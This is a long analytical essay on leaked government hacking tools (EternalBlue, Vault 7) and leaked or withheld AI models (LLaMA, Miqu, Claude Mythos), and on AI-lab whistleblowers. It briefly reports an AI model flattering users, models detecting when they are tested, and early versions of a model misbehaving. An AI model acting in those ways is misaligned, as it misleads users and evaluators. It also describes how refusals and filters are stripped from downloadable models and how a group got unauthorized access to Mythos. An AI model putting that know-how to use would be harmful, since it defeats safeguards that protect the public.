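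The encryption deprived American intelligence of information, including information about real threats. But it also protected millions of people who were not targets, and it kept out foreign spies who might have tapped the same cables. A leak that helps one terrorist cell hide has no such benefit. An official total of lost intelligence that counts both cases as damage is little help in judging whether the disclosure was justified.

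The losses are also hard to attribute. A target who goes quiet may have read about the NSA or may have changed phones for some other reason. Careful targets already assumed someone was listening. Osama bin Laden had no telephone or internet connection in the house where American forces found him in 2011, and relied on couriers. The committee itself wrote that some disclosures sped up trends that were already reducing what the agencies could collect. News coverage probably helped less careful targets more, because they had not known which services to avoid.

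How much a disclosure helps surveillance targets depends on its details. The Verizon order named no suspects, and avoiding that program would have meant giving up ordinary phone calls or constantly changing phones. The PRISM slides were more useful to a target because they named companies. In June 2013, Snowden also showed the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, the internet addresses of computers in Hong Kong and mainland China that he said the NSA had hacked. The owner of a listed computer could disconnect it the same day. The newspaper could have reported that the NSA hacked civilian targets in China without seeing the addresses. The case for disclosing the hacking at all is also weaker than the case for disclosing the phone records program, because most citizens expect the NSA to spy on rival states.

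An agency can often rebuild what it loses this way by finding a new point of access or a new source. The committee reported that the government had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars to limit the damage from Snowden's disclosures and would eventually spend billions. But no amount of spending can take back a capability once an adversary has copied it, as the NSA learned when its hacking tools leaked in 2016 and 2017.

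## The NSA and CIA hacking tools, 2016 to 2017

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began posting working NSA hacking tools online. In March 2017 WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, began releasing internal CIA papers about similar tools, at first without the code. Attackers soon used one of the NSA tools in two of the most damaging cyberattacks in history. No comparable attacks followed the CIA leak, though the public learned at least as much from it about how governments collect software flaws.

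### Who the Shadow Brokers were

Hacking tools like these rely on exploits, programs that use flaws in software to get into computers. The most valuable exploits use flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. The Shadow Brokers' first release included exploits for network equipment from companies such as Cisco and Fortinet. The group held back about 40 percent of its material and asked for half a billion dollars to publish it. Fortune (2016) reported that the group had received about $24 and that most people thought the sale was a publicity stunt.

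After ten years, nobody has established who the Shadow Brokers were (TechCrunch, *Ghost hackers*, 2026). In September 2016, a Reuters story in Fortune (2016) reported that investigators were focusing on the theory that an NSA operative had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer, where Russian hackers found them. More than a year later, investigators still did not know whether the tools had been taken by a hacker, an insider or both, according to a *New York Times* report summarised by the security company Sophos (2017). Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, went to prison for hoarding secret files at home, but prosecutors never accused him of giving any to the group.

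The motive is just as unclear. The security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* (2017) that the tools were worth far more to a foreign government if it kept them secret. The group can't be counted as a principled insider, because it may not have included an insider and nothing suggests that it acted on principle. Its releases are still the best evidence of what happens when somebody publishes a government's working software.

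### EternalBlue, from the patch to NotPetya

For more than five years, the NSA used the most powerful of the tools, EternalBlue, to break into computers running Microsoft Windows. A former employee quoted in IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* called the intelligence the tool produced "unreal", and another warned that a target who discovered the exploit could turn it on the entire Defense Department. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough that they should tell Microsoft.

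The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that EternalBlue, the tool that exploited it, had been stolen. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) concluded that the agency finally considered disclosing the flaw when it could no longer prevent the tool's release. On March 14, 2017, Microsoft issued a software update to fix the flaw. It did not say who had reported the problem, and the NSA did not tell the public how serious it was. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on April 14.

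Four weeks later, on May 12, somebody released WannaCry, a program that locked a computer's files and demanded payment to unlock them. It was also a worm, spreading from machine to machine by itself using a modified version of EternalBlue. *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, put the number of affected computers at more than 200,000 in at least 100 countries. American officials later put it at more than 300,000 in 150 countries.

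The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts that run hospitals and other services in England, although the health service was not a specific target. Staff went back to pen and paper, five areas sent emergency patients elsewhere, and the service estimated that it had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. The damage would have been worse if a researcher, Marcus Hutchins, had not stopped the worm that same evening. The worm tried to contact an unregistered web address and shut itself down if it got an answer, so he registered the address.

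In December the American government blamed North Korea. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, said the attack had "cost billions". At a White House briefing (2017) he added that paying the ransom had not unlocked anyone's files, and that the North Koreans probably hadn't made much money.

NotPetya followed on June 27. Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to an accounting program that Ukrainian companies used for their taxes, and it spread to at least 65 countries, according to CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis* (2025), a study for an American programme that protects industrial systems. It looked like ransomware, but the encryption was irreversible. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* describes nearly $1 billion in losses at three victims. One of them, a Pennsylvania hospital system, lost access to computers for surgery, radiology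 and cardiology for about a week. The usual estimate of the total damage is $10 billion, a White House figure that Bossert confirmed to Wired in 2018.

The leak is only partly to blame for that damage. NotPetya combined EternalBlue with Mimikatz, a tool that a French researcher had created in 2011 to show that Windows left passwords in a computer's memory. NotPetya could take passwords from one machine and use them to enter others on the same network, including patched ones. Nobody has worked out how much of the $10 billion in damage would have happened without EternalBlue. WannaCry's damage is easier to attribute to the leak, because WannaCry depended on EternalBlue to spread.

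### Vault 7

WikiLeaks began publishing the CIA files, which it called Vault 7, on March 7, 2017, a week before Microsoft's patch. The first batch contained 8,761 documents and attachments, which described ways of breaking into iPhones, Android phones and Windows computers, and of turning Samsung televisions into listening devices. They also described a group inside the CIA that collected other countries' hacking techniques. The Conversation noted that the CIA could use these techniques to direct suspicion elsewhere.

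WikiLeaks also had the code, but said in its announcement, reprinted by Common Dreams (2017), that it was "avoiding the distribution of 'armed' cyberweapons" until people agreed on how to analyse, disarm and publish them. It had also removed details of tens of thousands of CIA targets and attack machines. Its founder, Julian Assange, offered to give the affected companies more technical details privately so they could prepare fixes.

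Even without the code, the documents helped with repairs. Cisco engineers read them and found a flaw in more than 300 models of the company's network switches. A hostile reader could look for the same clues, so leaving out the code did not make the release harmless, but an attacker still had to find the flaw and write an exploit for it.

WikiLeaks later published some source code, the text that programmers write. At the end of March it released the code of a tool for disguising who had written a piece of CIA malware, and in November the code of a system for controlling malware already installed on a target's computer. WikiLeaks said the November release contained no unknown flaws that others could reuse. This code was less dangerous than EternalBlue, since neither program was a way of breaking into computers. But WikiLeaks alone decided to publish it, before the public debate that was supposed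 to come first had produced any agreement.

A jury found that Joshua Schulte, a programmer who had helped build the CIA tools, had leaked them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, he quarrelled with a colleague, was moved to another branch and lost his administrator privileges. In April 2016 he used a session he had secretly left open to copy his group's entire archive of tools, then sent it to WikiLeaks from home. Prosecutors said he wanted revenge on the CIA. Schulte told the FBI he had not taken or leaked anything, and pleaded not guilty.

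His first trial, in 2020, ended without a verdict on the main charges, though the jury convicted him of contempt of court and lying to the FBI. A second jury convicted him of the leak in July 2022. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years, compared with 14 for Klaus Fuchs. Most of the sentence was for the leak, and the rest was for possessing images of child sexual abuse. *A record sentence in the 'Vault 7' leak case*, by the press freedom group RCFP, called it the longest sentence so far for disclosing defence secrets outside traditional spying for a state.

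Schulte was more likely motivated by revenge than by the aim WikiLeaks attributed to its source. WikiLeaks said he wanted a public debate about whether the CIA's hacking exceeded its powers and who should control such weapons. But he stole the files within weeks of losing his privileges. He also took everything his group had built, as Snowden had taken files unrelated to privacy, and someone who only wanted to start a debate wouldn't have needed the code. Schulte wrote from jail about an "information war" that would close embassies and end American occupations, but those plans date from 2018, two years after the theft.

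### What the public learned about hoarded flaws

An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in Windows can report it, which protects everyone who uses Windows, or keep it for spying, which leaves them exposed to anyone else who finds it. The American government has a procedure for making this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The public knew the procedure existed but not how well it worked. Schneier complained in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* that outsiders could not tell whether all flaws went through the process or whether officials ever reconsidered the ones they kept.

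Vice reported that the first Vault 7 documents referred to dozens of exploits for flaws unknown to the products' manufacturers. Readers could therefore learn in March 2017, without seeing any code, that the CIA knew of flaws in the phones and computers they used and had not told the manufacturers. The documents did not show them how much harm one such flaw might do.

The most telling facts about EternalBlue came from former officials. In May 2017 they told Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg of the *Washington Post* how long the NSA had kept the flaw, that some of them had been afraid of it, and what had finally made the agency tell Microsoft. The exploit itself showed only that the flaw existed and how to use it. The officials might not have talked if the tool had never leaked, but an insider could have told the same story a year earlier without releasing any code.

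Leaked code is better evidence than an anonymous official's word. In August 2016 The Intercept showed that the Shadow Brokers' material was genuine by matching a string of characters in it to one in an unpublished NSA manual from Snowden's archive. But an insider could have provided similar proof without publishing the code, by letting a trusted specialist run the exploit on a test machine.

A harder objection is that documents might have been ignored. WannaCry made the hoarding of software flaws a political problem, as Vault 7 had not. Two days after the attack, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the situation to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American military in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, and called for a rule requiring governments to report flaws to software makers. In November the White House published the rules of its procedure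 for deciding whether to disclose flaws. At the December briefing, Bossert said the government reported almost 90 percent of the flaws it found. That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because a single flaw like the one EternalBlue exploited can matter more than hundreds of minor ones.

So the release of working tools probably did speed up reform, but it did so because criminals and governments used one of them against hospitals and businesses. The reform was also modest, and the government still keeps some software flaws secret. A leaker who counted on this effect would be relying on strangers getting hurt to bring about reform.

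### Whether release forces repairs

Defenders of publishing exploits often say, with some justification, that companies repair flaws only when they have to. Without the theft, the NSA might have kept EternalBlue secret for years longer, and North Korea or Russia might have found the same flaw independently and used it before a patch existed.

The timing weakens the case for publication, though, because Microsoft released its patch a month before the exploit was published. The theft, and the fear of what the thieves would do, had already got the flaw repaired, so publishing EternalBlue in April could only add pressure on users to install the patch. That pressure was not enough. Microsoft noted that many computers were still vulnerable two months after the patch, and the machines WannaCry locked were among them.

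Such repairs can spread slowly, as they did in the health service. Its digital agency had sent urgent alerts about the patch in March and April. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, but nobody had installed the patch on them. A minority ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting for ordinary customers. The agency had inspected the cybersecurity of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Patients had operations cancelled because of security weaknesses they could do nothing about.

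A skilled attacker could have compared Windows before and after the March patch, found the flaw and written an exploit. That weakens the claim that the leak caused everything that followed. But this work takes time and expertise, and some attackers would have failed or finished after more machines had the patch. Hans Bethe had made a similar argument for keeping the principle of the hydrogen bomb secret.

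An insider who wanted the flaw fixed could have reported it privately to Microsoft. She would still have disclosed a capability without authorisation, but to the one company that could repair the flaw for everyone. Once most users had installed the patch, she could have told a journalist how long the NSA had kept the flaw secret. The public would have learned about the hoarding without needing the exploit.

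### Closer to model weights than to a bomb design

The Soviet Union took about four years to test a copy of the bomb that Fuchs had described. North Korea, a much poorer country under heavy sanctions, launched a worldwide attack 28 days after the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. The NSA had already done the difficult work of developing the exploit, which could be copied as a file.

Like the hacking tools, model weights are a finished product, although running them takes far more hardware. Recipients can also alter both. WannaCry used a modified version of EternalBlue, and NotPetya combined EternalBlue with another tool. Similarly, someone with leaked weights could retrain the model or connect it to other software.

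The owner's rules do not bind the new users either. Bossert said that the government used the flaws it kept only for specific national security purposes and never attacked anyone indiscriminately. Even if that is true, the government's restraint did not protect the hospitals, because North Korea had the tool and was not bound by the government's rules. An AI company's own safeguards likewise do not bind people who obtain its leaked model weights.

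The comparison fails when it comes to undoing the damage. Copies of EternalBlue still exist, but they don't work on machines with Microsoft's patch. Microsoft could prepare the patch in advance because the NSA could tell the company exactly what to fix.

A capable general model doesn't depend on any one software flaw. Companies could patch the holes that people found with a leaked model, but that would not stop others from using it for fraud or for help with a biological weapon. Each use would need its own defence, and some might have none. A lab that discovered a theft could warn the world, as the NSA warned Microsoft, but no single patch would stop the misuse.

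Comparing model weights to the Shadow Brokers' tools understates the possible benefits of leaking weights, because leaking the tools had hardly any. Almost the only honest use for EternalBlue is testing whether a computer is protected against it, whereas a leaked model could also help students, doctors and programmers. Someone deciding whether to leak weights could reasonably count those benefits, but she would have to weigh them against harms she couldn't list in advance.

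## Leaked weights and a withheld model: LLaMA, Miqu and Claude Mythos

The weights of two well-known language models have leaked, and neither leak caused anything like WannaCry. In March 2023 somebody put Meta's LLaMA models on a file-sharing network, and in January 2024 somebody uploaded a model from the French company Mistral under the name Miqu. In both cases the developer had already given the files to outsiders, and there is no evidence that a lab employee leaked either model on principle. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic decided in 2026 not to release generally, is closer to the case of an insider who objects to a lab withholding its technology. Outsiders learned about the model early and a few used it without permission, but nobody has reported that its weights leaked.

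### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion weights. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for the weights if they agreed to use them only for non-commercial research. Meta had already published the code for running the models and a paper on how it trained them, so the weights were the main thing it still controlled.

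That control lasted a week. On March 3 an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the files. BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file to each other as they download it, so there is no central server to shut down. Somebody then suggested, apparently as a joke, that Meta add the link to its own code page to save bandwidth. The leaker was probably one of the approved applicants or someone who knew one, and may have believed that everyone should have access to AI or just enjoyed the mischief.

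Meta admitted that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but it defended sharing the models with researchers. It also sent takedown requests to websites that helped people download them. In June two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg asking how the company had assessed the risks. A month later Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to almost anyone, including most businesses. The leak may have made that decision easier, though Meta also had a commercial reason to give away what its rivals were selling.

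Users adapted LLaMA quickly. A week after the leak, the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which could run the smallest model on a laptop. It used quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. The model's seven billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each but about 4 gigabytes at four bits, and the model still works nearly as well. Three days later, researchers at Stanford announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest model that followed instructions. They had trained it on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, for less than $600. In May the programmer Eric Hartford took the examples behind another LLaMA-based assistant, deleted those in which the assistant refused a request, and trained a new version that had never learned to refuse.

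Alpaca didn't depend on the leak, because university researchers could get LLaMA from Meta anyway. The leak gave the model to thousands of hobbyists who would never have qualified for access. Harm from the leak is hard to find. Critics expected a wave of spam and fraud, but LLaMA was weaker than ChatGPT, which fraudsters could already use. The case is good evidence of how fast people will modify a leaked model, but it doesn't show much about how dangerous a much stronger one would be.

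### Miqu, January 2024

On January 28, 2024, an account called miqudev uploaded a model with 70 billion weights to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, without saying who had made it. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral was then selling only as an online service. Three days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had built that model by training Llama 2 further.

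A watermark can help a company trace a leak if each customer gets a slightly different copy. Mensch did not say whether Mistral had found the employee this way. Nobody has published the employee's reasons, though Mensch's word "over-enthusiastic" suggests a fan more than a protester.

Mistral did little to stop the leak from spreading. Mensch commented on the upload page that the uploader might consider crediting the company, and the files stayed up. Users converted them back into a format suitable for training and blended the weights with those of other models. One popular blend, Midnight Miqu, was for writing fiction. Businesses had good reason not to use the model, since they had no licence. The leak did Mistral little harm, because the company announced a stronger model, Mistral Large, within a month.

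### How the public learned about Claude Mythos

Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document on the model's abilities and tests, the company first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems. It had never done a review like this before.

The public found out a month later because Anthropic had accidentally left nearly 3,000 unpublished files open. The software behind its website made every uploaded file public unless somebody changed a setting. On March 26, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported in Fortune that one of the files, a draft blog post, described Mythos as the most powerful model Anthropic had ever developed, expensive to run and far ahead of any other model at hacking.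 Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with a few customers. It also said that the exposed files did not involve its AI systems or core infrastructure, according to *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026), published the same day.

This leak was an accident, so it is not evidence of what an insider would choose. But it revealed much the same information an employee might give a journalist about a withheld model: its name, its abilities, the company's fears about it and the plan for releasing it. Readers gained no access to Mythos itself. Rival labs learned that a large improvement in models' hacking ability was possible, and software companies had a reason to look for their own flaws sooner.

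Anthropic made its own announcement on April 7. *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, that would use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic said that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it. The company did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It first wanted to develop safeguards that could block the most dangerous uses of such models.

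The *System Card* adds that Anthropic's formal safety policy did not require this decision, so an employee who thought the company was withholding too much, or too little, would have had no broken rule to report. She would have been disagreeing with a judgment Anthropic had already made public, along with many unflattering details about how early versions of the model had misbehaved.

### Proving a flaw without revealing it

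Anthropic had to persuade people that the danger was real while most of the flaws were still unrepaired. For some flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash of a description, a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a text. Nobody can work out the text from the string, and changing a single letter of the text gives a completely different string. Once a flaw is repaired, Anthropic can publish the description, and anyone can run the formula on it to confirm that the company had written that exact description in April.

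A leaker could use the same method by publishing the hash of an internal document on the day she spoke to a reporter, then releasing the document when it was safe. If the document were short or easy to guess, she would have to add random characters before hashing it, so that nobody could find the text by trying likely ones. The hash would show only that she had the document by the day she published the hash, so the reporter would still have to check that the document was genuine.

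Evidence from outsiders also supported Anthropic's main claim about the withheld model, though nobody had released the weights. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it had used the model to find and repair 271 flaws. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen.

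### Using the model without having it

A small group of unauthorized users gained access to Claude Mythos on the day it was announced. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on April 21, relied on documents and a person who feared reprisals. That person also supplied screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises how the group reached the model. One member of the group, which met in a private Discord chat, worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group then guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models. Because dull details from one leak can help people misuse something else, as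 they did here, an employee who wants to publish internal documents about a model should remove server addresses and naming conventions.

The group did not leak the model, despite the headline on that article. Its members could send Mythos questions and read the answers, but the weights stayed on computers they did not control. They could in principle have asked for help with an attack, though they reportedly did not use the model for hacking. Anthropic could cut them off as soon as it knew which account or connection they were using. But the group had been using the model regularly for two weeks and still had access when Bloomberg published its article.

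Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random Discord group had got in, China must have done so already. This was a guess, but he also made the stronger point that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made some unauthorised use almost inevitable.

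The partners used the model through Anthropic's service or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Unlike LLaMA's approved researchers and Mistral's early customers, they didn't receive the files, which is the main reason a careless or enthusiastic user could not repeat those leaks. The weights of a frontier model are now accessible to far fewer people, mostly staff of the lab and perhaps of the cloud companies that host it.

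Nobody has publicly confirmed that an insider leaked or a thief stole a frontier lab's weights in 2025 or 2026. The known incidents involved other technology. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). That code sends instructions to a Claude model but doesn't contain one. The best-known American prosecution for stealing AI secrets concerned Google's chips and data centres. The absence of a public case is only moderately reassuring, because a government that had stolen weights would keep quiet about it. Such a theft could stay hidden for decades, as Theodore Hall's spying did from the American public for half a century.

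### What a copy of the weights would add

Companies that sell access to a model usually add filters, separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people who run the model themselves can easily switch such filters off. Removing the model's own refusals takes some retraining, but people have already done this to thousands of downloadable text models.

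Anthropic also had a "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview, without any safeguards, which it used for some of its tests. An insider might be able to leak that version, and its recipients could then ask it for attacks on the first day, without having to remove safeguards.

Casper and colleagues found good evidence that filtering the training data reduces a model's knowledge of biological weapons. Whether filtering would work for hacking is much less clear, because attacking software takes the same skills as repairing it. Anthropic attributed Mythos's hacking ability to its general skill at programming and reasoning, so filtering out the hacking ability without damaging that general skill would probably have been very difficult.

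Developers also cannot monitor how people use a leaked model privately. Anthropic discovered that hackers working for the Chinese state were using Claude Code to break into about 30 organisations. It spent ten days investigating, banned the accounts and warned the victims. If the hackers had been running a leaked model on their own machines, Anthropic would have had no accounts to ban and might never have known about the attacks.

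A company can't withdraw a bad version of a model once it has published the weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that it flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published later that year and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could publish a better version, but it couldn't make people who had already downloaded the old one switch.

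### What it would cost to run

The smallest LLaMA model ran on a laptop. The largest downloadable models are now several hundred times bigger. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion weights (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Anthropic has not said how large Mythos Preview is, but described it in its draft post as expensive to run. The company priced it at $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) read and $125 per million written.

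If each chip rents for $3 an hour, renting the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for the earlier Kimi K3 would cost about $190 an hour, or $1.7 million a year. A criminal gang could afford a few days' rental. A single group could also run the model without any safeguards and sell access to anyone with a web browser.

The barrier also gets lower with time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card matched the best models within a year. People could speed this up by training a smaller model on a leaked model's answers, as the Stanford researchers did with answers from OpenAI's model.

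### How much of a lead a leak would give away

The three-month gap Raschka measured between downloadable and proprietary models is in general ability. The gap in hacking seems wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October. In the summer, AISI estimated it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

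A withheld model can have a longer lead, because the company has it for some time before anyone else can buy anything similar. On June 9, 2026, two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described it as the first Mythos-level model open to everyone, with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. On November 4, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Fable 5 on the index that Raschka used.

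These dates give a rough upper limit on how much sooner a leak could have made such a model public. Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally on February 24. If Fable 5 was at least as capable as the Preview, leaking the Preview's weights that day would have given the public a model of that general ability a little over eight months early. Leaking them on the day of the April announcement would have done so about seven months early. People who only wanted the model for ordinary work waited just two months for Fable 5, although Anthropic still controlled how they used it.

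Those seven months were valuable to defenders. AISI describes the gap between closed and downloadable models as preparation time for people with access to the closed ones. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June 2 the first 50 or so partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, and it announced access for about 150 more organisations. A leak in April would have given attackers the same tool before most of the repairs were ready.

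The best argument for a leak is that Anthropic was choosing who could prepare. A small software company or a hospital outside the programme had to hope that one of the partners would find the flaws in its software. With leaked weights, it could have checked the software itself. But attackers could have run the same model. After finding a flaw, the software's owner usually still has to write a repair, test it and install it on every machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that is still vulnerable.

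A leaked model gives attackers a shrinking advantage over the models they can already download. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in its source code before users receive the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a downloadable Chinese model, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. When the NSA's tools leaked in 2017, turning a fix into an attack took a skilled person. Anyone deciding whether a leak would do harm has to compare the withheld model with those available for download that month.

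### Secrets that leak in conversation

An employee who wanted to help another lab catch up might not need the weights, because she could tell it her company's algorithmic insights. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) identified 44 ways for such insights to get out. The experts they consulted thought that even weak adversaries could exploit employees' mistakes and carelessness, such as saying too much at a conference or leaving a screen where others can read it.

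Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a lab that learned one new method for halving the computing would gain the equivalent of about eight months of ordinary progress. It could then use the method on every model it trained afterwards, whereas a stolen model starts to go out of date at once. Specialists can also work out some of a developer's methods by studying leaked weights.

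This matters to an employee who only wants to expose her company's conduct. Suppose she tells a reporter that the lab has a secret model, and he asks why it is so much better than the others. An honest answer might include a sentence about the training method. That would help a rival lab, and readers don't need it to judge whether the company should have kept the model secret. She can decide beforehand not to answer that question.

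Companies can protect insights by dividing them up, so that each employee knows only what her own work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat this as the central principle, and they describe limits on researchers' travel and communication at the strictest levels. Such rules would limit the damage from both espionage and carelessness, but they would also leave fewer people inside the company who know enough to recognise that it is hiding something important.

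## What AI employees have disclosed, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, AI employees who went public under their own names mostly gave warnings containing almost no confidential information. Those who talked to reporters anonymously revealed more, nearly all of it about what their companies had done. The best-known exception appeared in a September 2026 article, which named a technique OpenAI had used to build its Astra model. Nobody has publicly identified the article's source. A month after it was published, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who deny leaking anything.

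### The Right to Warn letter

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that people who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it was removing some of the harshest terms. On June 4, thirteen people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. The Verge reported that six signers stayed anonymous.

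Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes the signers' argument that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The signers asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism, set up an anonymous way to report problems, let current and former staff raise concerns in public, and not retaliate against those who did. They wanted more freedom to disclose companies' conduct, but they did not ask to release technology and accepted that companies could go on protecting their trade secrets.

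In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers announced that they had filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleging that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) then wrote to Sam Altman that he feared the agreements were stopping employees from telling regulators what they had a legal right to disclose.

Platformer complained that people who sign such letters rarely connect their fears to particular products or decisions. The signers could answer that their agreements forbade them to say more. But one organiser, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked in OpenAI's governance division, gave the *New York Times* one specific example. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it.

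The test had taken place in India, and the Democratic lawmakers Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan pointed out in a letter to Altman that Microsoft had first denied testing GPT-4 there and then reversed course. One sentence about one product had let reporters catch a large company in a false denial, without revealing anything that would help someone build a model.

Other employees soon made similar claims to reporters. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of GPT-4 Omni to meet a May release date. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024). In April 2025 eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the *Financial Times* that the company had cut the time for it from months to days.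 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and had done so for OpenAI, supported their account.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in a post on X. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises his argument. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not decide on their own whether to build machines that could improve themselves beyond human ability.

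His most quoted claim was that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post, which contained no documents, had more than 115 million views by the next day.

Coxon gave up money by leaving Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. He still owned shares in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it would later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His admission that he had not seen this happen makes him more believable, since somebody who only wanted to hurt Anthropic would have left it out, but it also means that he had no hidden misconduct to reveal.

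Part of Coxon's warning was easy to check because it was about what people in the industry believe. Two of his former colleagues publicly confirmed it within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models behave as intended, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that the company had no plan yet for making a superintelligent model behave as intended. A leaked memo could hardly have been better evidence, because readers would have had to ask whether it was genuine and whether its author still agreed with it.

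Outside testers could also check Coxon's remark that models now detect when somebody is testing them. But neither Anthropic's internal documents nor the weights of its best model could settle his main prediction, that AI will kill people. A critic may reasonably think the prediction is wrong, but it's unfair to blame Coxon for not proving it with files.

The complaint is fairer about his judgment that neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon could have named a decision he thought irresponsible, such as a test OpenAI skipped or a warning a manager ignored. He gave no example, so readers had to decide whether to trust him.

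### What Congress did with the warning

Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action in the days after the post. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) lists their proposals. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill he had already introduced to require developers to build a "kill switch" into AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. They introduced it later that month, according to Reason magazine, and it has not become law. Senator Ruben Gallego suggested a special committee.

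Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed no sign of urgency, and the House had only four working days left before the November election. The senior Democrat on one committee told Axios anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

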